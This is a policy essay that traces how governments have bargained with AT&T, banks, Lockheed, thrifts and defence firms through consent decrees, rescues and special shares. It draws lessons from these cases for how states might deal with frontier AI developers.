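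Pai, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), argued that the deal helped AT&T gain a monopoly. The company stopped buying its rivals but swapped territory with them, which left many towns with a single telephone company. Independent companies that connected to AT&T's long-distance network also had to use it exclusively wherever possible.

Janson and Yoo are less critical. They found that the Bell System's purchases of lines fell every year from 1913 to 1916. If swaps had simply replaced purchases, AT&T would have kept acquiring lines at the old rate. The independents still had 45% of the market when Kingsbury wrote his letter, so AT&T's return to monopoly was not yet certain.

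The promises seem to have worked for about three years and then weakened as officials reinterpreted them. In 1914 the attorney general said a town could still merge its competing systems into one. From 1917 AT&T could buy a competitor if it sold as many telephones to other independents, as History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* describes. The independents had proposed that change themselves, because competing with AT&T in the same towns was expensive. Officials could relax the terms without asking Congress, and the companies the promises protected no longer wanted all of that protection. Important groups of customers also favoured mergers, because they needed to reach people on both networks and did not want to pay for two subscriptions.

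### Federal control in 1918 and 1919

The government took over the telephone system during the First World War but kept it for only a year. Congress authorised the takeover in July 1918 as an emergency measure, and Postmaster General Albert Burleson took control at the end of the month. The Post Office had nobody who could run a national telephone network, so he ordered the companies' managers and staff to carry on as before. In December he handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives.

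AT&T had little control over the terms at first. Vail told Burleson, "You fix it, and I'll be satisfied." But the contract Burleson approved in October 1918 was generous. The government guaranteed AT&T's dividend of $8 a share, covered its taxes, allowed 5.72% a year for depreciation and accepted liability for losses. Janson and Yoo concluded that the contract effectively guaranteed the company's earlier rate of return while the government took the risk.

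Customers and taxpayers bore the cost. Burleson introduced installation charges, raised long-distance rates by 20% and approved higher local rates. The rate increases totaled roughly $50 million. The system still lost money, and the Treasury paid about $9 million to AT&T and about $4 million to the independents. AT&T had forgiven another $4 million.

Burleson also undid part of the 1913 bargain, in which AT&T had promised the Justice Department that it would stop buying its competitors. Five years later, he was encouraging the company to buy them. He believed in a single national system, told competing companies to merge where they could and approved 34 mergers.

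Burleson wanted the government to keep the networks. A paper in the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* valued the Bell System's property at about $1.2 billion and expected the public to object mainly to the expense of buying it. By mid-1919, higher rates and a large strike had made federal control unpopular, and AT&T was asking for its property back. The government returned it at the end of July. In 1921 Congress removed antitrust obstacles to telephone mergers, with the support of AT&T and the independents.

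### A lawsuit and a weapons laboratory

The Justice Department sued AT&T again on 14 January 1949. AT&T bought most of its equipment from Western Electric without competitive bids, which shut other manufacturers out of the country's largest market for telephone equipment. The department wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, which would then be split into three companies.

Four months later the same government asked AT&T for help with nuclear weapons. Truman (1949) told AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, that the Atomic Energy Commission wanted Bell Labs to direct the Sandia laboratory in Albuquerque. Truman called this an opportunity to render "an exceptional service in the national interest". AT&T agreed to manage Sandia without a fee, and Western Electric took charge that November.

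Before agreeing that AT&T would run Sandia, Leroy Wilson pointed out to the commission that the government wanted the company because its research, manufacturing and operations worked together, while the Justice Department was suing to separate them. AT&T earned no profit from the laboratory, but running it gave the company a strong argument against the lawsuit.

AT&T's other defence work did pay. In the mid-1950s the Air Force signed contracts worth $240 million a year with AT&T and Western Electric for the telephone circuits of the national air defence system. A Democratic leader in the House attacked the contracts as a secret deal, though Time magazine portrayed him as mostly playing politics.

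### The 1956 consent decree

During the Korean War, the Defense Department asked the Justice Department to delay its case against AT&T. After President Eisenhower took office in 1953, the Justice Department and AT&T looked for a way to end it. Stanley Barnes, the new head of the Antitrust Division, had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to settle as many as he could. According to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*, which despite its title covers the AT&T case, Justice Department officials told the company in private meetings that they might let it keep Western Electric. They needed a concession in return to avoid looking soft on monopolies.

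AT&T persuaded the Defense Department that a break-up would damage national security, and defence officials lobbied Barnes to drop the case. In July 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to Attorney General Herbert Brownell that the lawsuit threatened important military work.

The FCC could have supplied an independent view when the Justice Department asked for its advice in 1955. Bernard Strassburg, a staff lawyer, drafted a reply. In one paragraph he admitted that the FCC did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would have made them, and in another he suggested that the agency lacked the resources to use its powers fully. The commissioners deleted both paragraphs.

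AT&T and the government announced a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as a binding order, on 24 January 1956.

| What the government sought in 1949 | What the decree required |
|---|---|
| AT&T to give up Western Electric, which would become three companies | AT&T kept Western Electric whole, but it could make equipment only for the Bell System and the government |
| Competitive bids for AT&T's purchases | No such duty |
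| Patent licences for all applicants | Existing patents free of royalties in most cases, later ones at a reasonable royalty |
| No general limit on AT&T's other businesses | AT&T confined to regulated communications, with an exception for government work |

Broadcasting Telecasting reported at the time that companies that wanted the royalty-free patents had to license their own patents to AT&T for a reasonable fee.

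Settling by consent decree also protected AT&T from the triple damages in private antitrust suits that a court judgment against it could have led to.

### What the House subcommittee found

The public could read the decree in 1956 but knew much less about how the two sides had reached it. The House Judiciary Committee's *Consent decree program of the Department of Justice* (1958) records the 17 days of hearings that the House antitrust subcommittee held on the AT&T settlement between March and May 1958. The subcommittee's report followed in January 1959.

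The investigation uncovered a memorandum by AT&T's general counsel, T. Brooke Price, about a private conversation with Brownell at a West Virginia resort in June 1953. Price wrote that the attorney general had suggested AT&T look for practices it could agree to give up "with no real injury to our business". The subcommittee also learned that AT&T, the defendant, had helped to write the defence secretary's letter to the Justice Department, which looked like the Pentagon's own assessment.

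Price was reporting to his own company and had reason to make the meeting sound promising, but his account fits the outcome. The influence of the defence argument is harder to judge. Barnes wanted to clear his caseload anyway, and the new administration was friendlier to business than Truman's. Californian regulators had also found Western Electric's prices 45% below the average of independent manufacturers, which weakened the government's case. AT&T would probably have got a milder settlement in 1956 even without Sandia, but its defence work gave the Justice Department a respectable reason to leave the company intact.

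### What the patents did for other companies

The licensing term mattered more than AT&T's critics expected. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, tested whether free access to Bell's patents led other companies to build on them. Inventors usually cite the earlier patents they build on, so they counted later citations to Bell's patents and compared them with citations to closely matched patents that other companies owned and the decree did not affect.

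In a 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that compulsory licensing increased follow-on innovation, measured by other inventors' citations of Bell's patents, by 17%. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

The increase was lasting, but it occurred only outside telecommunications. Small electronics firms could use Bell patents in products for other industries, while telephone equipment makers could use them too but had little chance of selling to their largest potential customer, the Bell System, which still bought from Western Electric. The free patents therefore helped the wider economy without fixing the problem that had prompted the lawsuit.

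Citations are an imperfect measure, because inventors can use an idea without patenting anything. The decree that opened the patents also barred AT&T from most other industries, so the absence of a giant competitor may have encouraged some newcomers. Neither problem explains well why telecommunications saw no increase. A government can secure benefits for others without breaking up a dominant firm, but the remedy has to reach the market the firm dominates.

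### The Pentagon loses the argument

The Justice Department sued AT&T a third time in 1974, again seeking a break-up. The trial began in 1981, just as President Reagan took office, and the Pentagon again objected. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told senators that the country's strategic forces depended on AT&T's network. His department urged the Justice Department to drop the case, arguing that one company could plan a national network and restore it after an attack much better than several could.

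This time the Justice Department refused. The attorney general had been a director of an AT&T subsidiary and stayed out of the case, so the decision fell to William Baxter, the new head of the Antitrust Division, who promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". President Reagan could have ordered him to stop but did not.

The dispute was also much further along than in 1953. Judge Harold Greene had heard the government's evidence in open court, and in September 1981 he refused to dismiss the case. AT&T now had to weigh a settlement against a serious chance of losing. The two sides settled on 8 January 1982.

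AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone monopolies, which became seven regional firms on 1 January 1984. It kept its long-distance network, Western Electric and Bell Labs. American Heritage noted that the settlement also freed AT&T from the 1956 limits on its business, so it could compete with IBM in the growing computer industry.

The settlement broke up AT&T but required the local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergency communications, which met part of the need Weinberger had described. If a frontier developer asked for leniency because the military relied on its models, the government could similarly enforce the law against the company while requiring that the service the military needs continue.

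Outsiders could see far more of this settlement than of the one in 1956. Under the Tunney Act of 1974, the government must publish a proposed antitrust settlement and take comments, and a judge must decide whether it serves the public interest. The company must also disclose most of its contacts with officials about the settlement. Ten days after the announcement, AT&T asked Judge Greene to follow the Act's procedure, according to the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the United States of America v. American Telephone & Telegraph*. Congress held hearings that month, and AT&T's chairman and Baxter testified (Subcommittee on Telecommunications, Consumer Protection, and Finance's *Proposed Antitrust Settlement of U.S. v. A.T.&T* (1982)). Greene required changes before he approved the settlement in August.

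### Surveillance after 2001

Telephone companies remained useful to the state after AT&T's break-up because calls and emails passed through their equipment. In October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect some international communications of people in the United States without court orders. The NSA also collected records of who had contacted whom, and it needed the companies' help to collect both.

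Federal law already protected a company that had a court order, or a written certification from the attorney general that the law required no warrant. For this programme the companies instead received letters, which officials sent regularly from late 2001 to early 2007, according to a 2007 Senate Intelligence Committee report. Every letter stated that the President had authorised the activities, and all but one stated that the attorney general had found them lawful. The exception, which covered less than 60 days, cited the same finding by the President's counsel.

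The public learned of the programme from the New York Times in December 2005. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, described a secret room in San Francisco where the company copied internet traffic for the NSA. Customers filed more than 40 lawsuits. In July 2006 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims against AT&T in one of them, because he thought no reasonable company could have believed that surveillance on the scale the customers alleged was legal.

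Congress ended the lawsuits with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. A court had to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that one of several grounds applied and the judge found substantial evidence for the certification. One ground covered help that a company gave between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, if the President had authorised the programme to prevent terrorism and the company had a written assurance that it was lawful. Another was that the company had not helped. The attorney general could keep the details secret, so a dismissal did not reveal which companies had cooperated. A judge dismissed the main cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

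Supporters argued that the companies had acted in good faith in an emergency. They feared that without immunity, companies would hesitate the next time officials asked for help. A company can't easily investigate a classified programme, so it is reasonable to let it rely on an official assurance. The opposing argument is that the law already specified which documents companies should ask for. By excusing those that had accepted less, Congress also removed the best opportunity for a court to decide whether the programme was legal.

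There is no public evidence that anyone promised the companies immunity in 2001. They had the letters, and Congress granted immunity almost seven years later under pressure from the administration and the industry. In a 2009 draft report leaked in 2013, the NSA's inspector general wrote that soon after the attacks, two unnamed companies had asked the agency how they could help. The Washington Post reported in 2013, also from leaked documents, that the NSA was paying companies $278 million that year for access to their networks.

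### Qwest's claim

The best-known refusal came from Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver. In May 2006 USA Today reported, citing unnamed sources, that Qwest had declined to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive until 2002, confirmed that Nacchio had refused.

Nacchio's second claim has much weaker support. In court papers released in October 2007, his lawyers said that he had met NSA officials on 27 February 2001 to discuss a large computing contract called Groundbreaker, and that the officials had also made a request he thought was illegal. The lawyers claimed that after he refused, the NSA denied Qwest work that the company had expected to win.

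Nacchio had a strong personal reason to say this. A jury had convicted him of insider trading that April for selling $52 million of Qwest shares while knowing the company was likely to miss its financial targets. If he had expected secret government contracts, his public optimism about Qwest would have looked more honest. The released papers were heavily redacted, and no contracting official has publicly supported his account. The courts let his conviction stand, but the jury did not hear the classified evidence, so its verdict does not settle what the NSA did.

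The contract awards do little to support his claim of retaliation. A team led by Computer Sciences Corporation, an established government contractor, won Groundbreaker in July 2001, and that choice can be explained without retaliation. Qwest also continued to win federal work. In March 2007 the General Services Administration chose it, with AT&T and Verizon, for one of the government's largest telecommunications contracts. That award is evidence against a lasting, government-wide punishment, but it is weaker evidence about the NSA in 2001, because a different agency made the decision six years later, when Qwest had a different chief executive.

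The meeting took place more than six months before the September attacks, which is another problem for the popular story that the NSA punished Qwest for refusing to join the surveillance that followed them. The public papers do not show what the officials asked for. The evidence that Qwest refused to hand over call records is fairly strong, but the claim that it lost contracts for refusing an NSA request remains unproven.

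Better evidence would have to come from the NSA's contracting files, which might show that officials assessed Qwest favourably and then reversed the assessment after the meeting without a commercial reason. If Nacchio's account is true, Qwest saw only that the work had gone to someone else, whereas Anthropic could challenge the exclusion of Claude in 2026 because the Pentagon had announced it and put its reasons in writing.

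## State rescues, special shares and leniency for banks and defence firms

AT&T usually bargained with the government as a profitable company. Some banks and defence firms have had to bargain while running out of money, when the state could offer more and ask for more in return. Governments have lent such firms money or guaranteed their debts, left rules unenforced, and held shares with special rights. Most of these cases ended long ago, so their results are on record.

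### The Lockheed guarantee of 1971

By the summer of 1971 Lockheed, the largest American defence contractor, had spent $900 million developing a passenger jet, the L-1011 TriStar, and was short of cash. The Nixon administration asked Congress to guarantee $250 million of bank loans, which the government would repay if Lockheed could not.

The House approved the guarantee by 192 votes to 189 (Time's *The Lockheed Bailout Battle*), and the Senate approved it on 2 August by 49 to 48 (Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 164*). Lockheed had warned that without the guarantee it would run out of money before Congress returned from its summer break. That deadline gave the company leverage because legislators had no time to work out an alternative.

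David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, supported the guarantee of Lockheed's loans but warned senators against the precedent of helping "any company that gets into trouble", Time reported. In a statement published by the American Presidency Project, President Nixon cited tens of thousands of jobs and Lockheed's importance to defence. But the loans were for finishing a commercial airliner. An AI developer could similarly cite its military work to win support for data centres that mostly serve consumers.

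The U.S. Congress, in the *Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1971), attached strict conditions. A board made up of the Treasury secretary and the chairmen of the Federal Reserve and the SEC ran the scheme. While a guaranteed loan was outstanding:

- the borrower could not pay dividends on its common stock unless the board agreed;
- the board could inspect its books and block sales of assets that might affect repayment;
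- the government came ahead of the banks in any claim on the collateral;
- Congress's auditors examined the borrower's accounts and reported on them.

If bad management had caused the trouble, the board had to insist on changes before guaranteeing anything.

Any major business could apply under the Act, but only Lockheed did. In 1971 the company forecast that it would need $150 million in guaranteed loans. By April 1974 it expected to need the full $250 million and wanted to postpone final repayment from 1975 to 1977, according to Congress's audit office, the GAO. The guarantee gave officials control over Lockheed, but the more the company borrowed under it, the more the government would lose if Lockheed failed.

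Lockheed's guaranteed borrowing peaked at $245 million in September 1974. In October 1977, more than two months before the guarantee was due to expire, the company and its 24 banks replaced it with ordinary credit. Staats (1978) reported in *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* that the government never had to pay and that it earned $30.5 million in fees and interest after expenses.

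The profit does not show that the government charged enough for the risk. The Act required the board to set fees so that Lockheed's total cost matched the market cost of a comparable loan. But the banks had to certify that they would not lend without the guarantee, so there was no real market price to match.

### Capital for nine banks in October 2008

In October 2008 the US Treasury put $125 billion into nine large financial institutions, including Bank of America, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. The nine held about 75% of the assets of American-owned banks, according to *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (2009), an audit by the special inspector general for the rescue programme. Officials chose them mainly because their failure could have brought down the financial system.

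The programme was formally voluntary, but talking points prepared for Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson's meeting with the nine chief executives included a warning that if a bank found the capital unappealing, "your regulator will require it in any circumstance" (CNN's *Treasury pressed banks to take bailout* (2009)). The talking points show that officials had planned to back the request with their regulatory powers, although they don't prove what Paulson said. Nobody has documented a similar plan for OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 preview.

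Officials had reason to want every bank to take part, because a bank that accepted help alone would have looked weak. They also described all nine banks as healthy, although senior officials had serious concerns about some of them. An investor who believed this description would have misjudged the risk of buying the weaker banks' shares. SIGTARP concluded that the government should describe such programmes more accurately in future.

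The rescue gave the banks some leverage too. Bank of America had agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, another of the nine, but considered withdrawing in December because of Merrill's losses. Officials thought withdrawal might destabilise both firms and the wider markets, and urged it to go ahead. Bank of America completed the purchase, and the Treasury invested another $20 billion in the bank. Officials could put pressure on Bank of America, but its failure would have been too damaging for them to allow.

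Most of the nine banks repaid the Treasury in 2009. Congress had given them a strong reason to hurry by tightening limits on executive pay at banks that still held public money. The Treasury invested about $205 billion across all participating banks and recovered roughly $227 billion.

Smaller banks had to apply through their regulators and could wait up to six months for the money. The government then let large banks leave the programme without meeting established criteria while holding small ones to stricter standards, according to SIGTARP's *The Legacy of TARP's Bank Bailout Known as the Capital Purchase Program* (2015). Officials applied the programme's published terms most flexibly to the banks whose failure they feared most.

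### Measuring a guarantee that nobody has promised

The 2008 rescues strengthened the suspicion that large banks had an implicit government guarantee. No contract contains such a guarantee, so economists look for evidence of it in the interest rates that lenders charge those banks.

Economists who test whether investors expect a bank rescue usually start with the bond spread, the difference in yield between a bank's bond and a Treasury bond of the same maturity. Investors demand a higher spread when they see more risk. If a large bank and a small one are equally risky but the large one pays 4% and the small one 4.5%, the half-point difference might reflect an expectation that the government would rescue the large bank.

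It might also have other causes. A large bank's bonds are easier to resell, and its business may be more diversified. Economists therefore use data on many banks to estimate an equation such as:

spread = a + b × size + c × credit risk + d × (size × credit risk) + other factors

The last coefficient, d, is especially informative because a guarantee is worth most when a bank is in danger. If investors expect large banks to be rescued, size should reduce the spread more as credit risk rises, making d negative.

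GAO's *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014) compared the results of 42 models of what American bank groups paid to borrow. In all of them, larger groups paid less than smaller ones in 2008 and 2009. In more than half, larger groups paid more from 2011 to 2013. But most of the models also suggested that larger groups would again have paid less if credit risk had been as high as in the crisis. New rules had reduced investors' expectations of a rescue but had not removed them.

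A witness at the Senate hearing on the GAO report called measuring the subsidy "an elusive quest" because many other factors affect borrowing costs (American Action Forum's *Examining the GAO Report on Expectations of Government Support* (2014)). The 42 models' agreement about the crisis years is strong evidence that large banks had an advantage, but weaker evidence that a guarantee caused all of it.

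GAO's result is about banks and cannot be used to estimate what OpenAI saves on its debts. The method requires many similar borrowers of different sizes, and there are only a few frontier developers. One of them, Google, can borrow on the strength of its advertising business. Data from calm markets would also be of little use, because lenders would have no reason to put much value on a rescue until a developer was in trouble.

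### Leniency for the savings banks

American savings banks, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and made long-term mortgage loans at fixed rates. When interest rates rose around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than they earned on their loans. About 435 failed between 1981 and 1983.

The FSLIC, a federal insurance fund, had to compensate depositors when thrifts failed. By 1985 it had $4.55 billion in reserves, while closing every insolvent thrift would have cost an estimated $15.8 billion, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996). Regulators had already cut thrifts' minimum capital, their cushion against losses, from 5% of assets to 3%, and had allowed accounting methods that made weak thrifts look stronger.

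They also persuaded healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over failing ones. Lacking the cash to pay buyers enough, they offered favourable accounting instead. Suppose a failing thrift owed depositors $1 billion and had loans with a face value of $1 billion that were worth only $800 million. The deal worked as follows:

1. The buyer took on the deposits and the loans, and recorded the $200 million shortfall as an asset called supervisory goodwill.
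2. Regulators counted this goodwill as capital, although it could not pay a single depositor.
3. The buyer could write the goodwill off over as long as 40 years, at a cost of $5 million a year.
4. Borrowers would eventually repay the loans at face value, so the buyer could record the $200 million difference as income over about seven years, or nearly $29 million a year.

For seven years the buyer showed a paper profit of almost $24 million a year on a thrift that was insolvent when acquired. After that the income stopped, but the write-offs continued for another 33 years.

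There were more than 300 such mergers between 1980 and 1986, and only 48 liquidations. An FSLIC director claimed that mergers had historically cost about 70% as much as liquidation, but GAO suspected that the agency's analyses understated the cost to the government. Leniency was attractive because it didn't require Congress to vote for more money. It could tempt an agency with little to spend on AI developers for the same reason.

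The cost kept growing while weak thrifts stayed open. GAO estimated in early 1989 that the fund needed $85 billion, and one report put the total public cost through 1995 at $140 billion. The increase from the 1985 estimate of $15.8 billion overstates the cost of delay, because that estimate covered only thrifts that were already insolvent, and others failed later for different reasons. But delay probably accounted for much of the increase, because owners with little of their own money left to lose could gamble on risky loans, knowing that the insurance fund would bear most of the losses.

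### Why the promises were enforceable

Congress ended the leniency in 1989. It required thrifts to hold core capital of at least 3% of assets and phased out the use of goodwill to meet that requirement. More than 500 thrifts reported failing at least one of the new capital tests. Regulators seized two thrifts created through these mergers, owned by Winstar and Statesman. A third, Glendale, survived by raising private capital. All three buyers sued for breach of contract.

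The government argued that it could not bargain away Congress's power to change the law. American courts presume that a government keeps this power unless a contract gives it up in unmistakable terms. The government also relied on a rule that protects it from contract claims when it passes a "public and general" law.

The Supreme Court ruled for the buyers, seven to two. Four of the seven justices read the contracts as allocating a risk: Congress remained free to change the rules, but the government had agreed to bear the loss if it did. The other three thought the government had promised particular regulatory treatment clearly enough to overcome the presumption. In return, the buyers had taken on debts that the insurance fund would otherwise have had to pay.

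Other buyers had similar claims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Appropriate Source for Payment of Judgments and Settlements* concluded that many of the resulting awards would count as liabilities of the old insurance fund. The public was therefore still paying for the leniency after Congress had ended it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit later upheld damages in a case where Congress had withdrawn promised benefits, because the withdrawal breached the government's implied duty of good faith.

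The buyers had leverage while regulators were short of cash, lost it in 1989 and recovered some of it in court. If the Commerce Department reimposed export controls, Anthropic would have more difficulty using *Winstar*. In its letter of 30 June 2026, the department reserved the right to reconsider, which is nearly the opposite of promising to bear the cost of a change. A developer wanting similar protection would need a contract with specific terms, signed by an official with the authority to agree to them.

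### British special shares and the BAA ruling

When Britain privatised state companies in the 1980s, it kept some control by holding special shares in companies including the defence firms Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace, now BAE Systems. According to The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA*, such shares let the government block foreign takeovers or asset sales, or set rules on directors' nationality. Each company's board made the everyday decisions but knew that some deals would need a minister's consent.

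The airport operator BAA, whose airports included Heathrow, had a similar arrangement from 1987. It needed the government's consent to sell an airport or wind itself up. Its articles also barred any investor from holding more than 15% of the voting shares, which made a takeover practically impossible.

On 13 May 2003, in a case brought by the European Commission, the European Court of Justice ruled that these arrangements restricted the free movement of capital. Britain had argued that they did not affect access to the market and that BAA's articles were a matter of private company law. Britain did not defend the arrangements on public-interest grounds, so the court did not decide whether protecting airports could justify them.

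Its ruling on Spain the same day is more useful for judging other special shares. The court accepted that a state might need some control over oil, electricity or telecommunications companies to secure supplies in a crisis. But according to the European Court of Justice's *The Court Finds Against the Spanish and United Kingdom Rules* (2003), a system of prior approval had to use objective criteria that companies knew in advance and give anyone affected a legal remedy. The court rejected Spain's system because it gave officials very broad discretion and left judges without precise criteria for reviewing their decisions.

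Breaking Travel News' *UK Government Gives Up BAA Stake* reported that the British government gave up its special share in BAA after the ruling. A consortium led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA in 2006, so the restrictions had probably mattered. Britain kept its special shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, which it has now held for about four decades. Davies saw little chance that the Commission would challenge them, and EU treaties give governments more freedom to protect arms production.

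The court's conditions would apply to a French special share in Mistral, but not to an American one in OpenAI. The United States has no equivalent rule requiring its government to publish the circumstances in which it would use a veto. According to R Street, which opposes state stakes in AI companies, the Trump administration has used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

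Even an ordinary shareholding can give a government control at a critical moment. R Street recounts that in 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault temporarily from 15% to almost 20%. With the larger stake, it defeated a proposal from Renault's board that would have denied it double voting rights. A government with a small stake in an AI developer might likewise increase it during a serious dispute.

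### AIG and the Starr lawsuits

The American government took a much larger share of American International Group (AIG). The insurer had sold contracts that protected other financial firms against losses on mortgage-related debt, and when the housing market fell, those firms demanded cash. On Friday 12 September 2008, AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it needed $13 billion to $18 billion. Over the weekend the figure rose above $75 billion.

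On 16 September AIG's board accepted an $85 billion loan, with one director dissenting. The terms were much harsher than those the nine banks received a month later.

| | AIG | The nine banks |
|---|---|---|
| Support | A loan of up to $85 billion | $125 billion for preferred shares |
| Annual cost | 12% interest, plus fees | A 5% dividend, rising to 9% after five years |
| Ownership | 79.9% of the company | Warrants to buy ordinary shares |
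| Management | The government replaced the chief executive | Chief executives kept their jobs |

AIG had almost no bargaining power, since its only alternative was bankruptcy. It owed money to many large banks, and the rescue let it pay them in full while its own shareholders gave up four-fifths of the company. If a developer's failure threatened its suppliers and lenders, a government could rescue the developer mainly for their benefit and still take most of the company from its owners.

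Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government in 2011. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Wheeler (2015) ruled that the Federal Reserve could lend to AIG but had no legal authority to demand its shares. He rejected the argument that AIG had agreed voluntarily, citing "a complete mismatch of negotiating leverage". In an email included in the evidence, a law firm advising the New York Fed wrote that the government was "on thin ice and they know it".

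Starr still received nothing. Without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless, so Wheeler found that the shareholders had suffered no financial loss.

On appeal, the court set aside even the finding that the government had acted illegally (Prost and Wallach, 2017, *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*). It held that any claim over the shares belonged to AIG, whose board had refused to sue. It did not decide whether the Federal Reserve had the power to take the shares. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018 (SCOTUSblog, *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*).

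By then the government had long since sold its ordinary shares in AIG. The sales, made between May 2011 and December 2012, produced a gain of at least $17.6 billion, and AIG repaid the loan with about $6.7 billion in interest and fees. The arrangement lasted a little over four years, but the lawsuit took more than six and left the main legal question open. If an AI developer accepted a legally doubtful demand in return for a rescue, its shareholders might likewise convince a judge that the demand was illegal and still have no right to sue.

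### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

Banks can collapse within days because depositors and other short-term creditors can demand their money. ChatGPT users have no savings with OpenAI to withdraw, so they cannot start a run. If OpenAI closed, they would lose a service and its lenders would lose money. A developer can still run short of cash when lenders refuse to renew its loans, but officials would probably have longer than a weekend to respond.

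Deposit insurance also made the public responsible for the thrifts' losses before anyone decided to rescue them. The government has not insured AI developers' debts, so letting an insolvent developer stay open would not automatically add to what the public owes. Leniency on safety, however, could harm people outside the company, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Congress could see from the insurance fund's deficit that its policy on thrifts was failing, but there is no comparable figure for an unenforced safety rule.

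Lockheed's factories and BAA's airports could not easily move, so a veto over selling them gave the state real control. But much of an AI developer's value lies in its model weights, which someone can copy in hours, and in its researchers, who can resign. A special share could let the state block a sale of the weights, but it would not stop researchers from resigning. Data centres are harder to move, but they often belong to other companies.

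Defence firms often sell their main products to a single buyer. A government that orders a military aircraft sets the requirements, pays for much of the development and may have no other supplier. This mutual dependence helps explain why Britain has kept its special shares in defence companies for so long. OpenAI, by contrast, sells to businesses and consumers around the world, and the Pentagon has several other AI suppliers. Either side can therefore end the relationship more easily, unless the government uses a power, such as export control, that affects the developer's other customers.

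R Street argues that state ownership would be more dangerous in AI than in aircraft or cars, because models produce information that people use to form beliefs. A government that influenced a model's answers about an election could help itself stay in power, whereas keeping an unprofitable steel plant open would waste money. None of the rescues or special shares described here tested that risk, so their financial success is no evidence that a similar stake in an AI developer would be safe.

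## Arguments for and against governing by private agreement

Legal scholars debated government by threat and by deal long before officials tried either on AI developers. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defended regulators who tell an industry what they want and hint at the consequences instead of making a rule. Steven Davidoff and David Zaring were more critical in "Regulation by Deal", posted in November 2008 while US officials were rescuing the financial system through a series of negotiated deals. They complained that dealmakers "do not always take the long view or place value on consistency", as quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

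### The case for informality

The argument for negotiating with AI developers runs as follows:

1. AI capabilities change faster than officials can write rules.
2. Developers hold most of the information that good rules would need.
3. Some of that information has to stay secret.
4. Officials can reverse an agreement more cheaply than a law.
5. For now, therefore, negotiation serves the public better than law.

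Wu's essay argues for informal tools on grounds of speed. Without them, an agency must either make a rule or leave a new industry alone. A rule may last for many years even if officials barely understood the facts when they wrote it, while leaving the industry alone gives the public no say as companies settle their habits. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer makes a related case for "soft law", meaning informal and experimental solutions, because Congress has fallen behind and agencies are overwhelmed. He still objected to the secrecy of the August framework.

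Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, argues that Wu presents a false choice, because an agency can open an inquiry, hold workshops or use the emergency rulemaking procedure that American law already provides. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that general common-law principles can govern new technologies without new statutes. For example, a hospital could sue over a carelessly designed AI product even if Congress had not yet defined a frontier model. But it could sue only after the harm occurred, which would be too late if the product had disabled a power grid.

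Technical thresholds can quickly go out of date as AI models improve, which is a good reason to keep them out of a statute. That reason does not apply to procedural rules, such as a requirement that officials answer a developer within 30 days and give reasons.

Developers know more about AI than officials do. Fewer than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into government, Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute said in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Money is part of the reason. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out the AI Action Plan and has $15 million, though the Associated Press reported $10 million. The $69 million shortfall is less than 1% of what the government put into Intel. The gap in knowledge also makes negotiation riskier, because officials who can't test a model themselves can't tell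 what a developer's concession is worth.

Bank supervision is the best precedent for secrecy. Zaring (2023), in *The Corporatist Foundations of Financial Regulation*, points out that banks prosper under supervision that is secret and that courts do not review. He thinks this challenges the usual belief that openness produces better regulation. But prosperous banks do not prove that the public is well protected. Zaring also describes bank regulation as unresponsive to the President, which makes it harder for a president to use the secrecy against a company he dislikes. The AI framework, by contrast, comes from the White House, and officials have withheld its procedures as well as its technical tests.

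The evidence on reversing agreements is mixed. Wu wrote that an agency can usually retract a threat that proves unnecessary. Brito replied that Wu cited no evidence for this, and that regulators may stand firm to protect their reputations. His main example is Buckyballs, a magnetic desk toy. He says threats from safety regulators drove its maker out of business. The regulators had a reason to act, since children had swallowed the magnets, but retracting the threats would not have helped the company once it had closed.

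Informal policies can also last too long. Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, found that the Food and Drug Administration relied on threats to regulate medical software in the late 1980s, then let those threats become outdated as computing changed radically. In the AI cases so far, officials have lifted restrictions on particular models within weeks, but the expectation that a developer will clear its launch with the White House may be much harder to remove.

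Even if the first four premises were true, the conclusion would also depend on officials using their freedom for the public's benefit. Wu accepted this. Brito quotes him as writing that threats rely on "faith that agencies will be good proxies for the public's interest". Wu also regarded some threats as abusive, including those that get around explicit limits set by Congress. The government's share of Nvidia's sales to China would be abusive by that standard if critics are right that the Export Control Reform Act forbids it.

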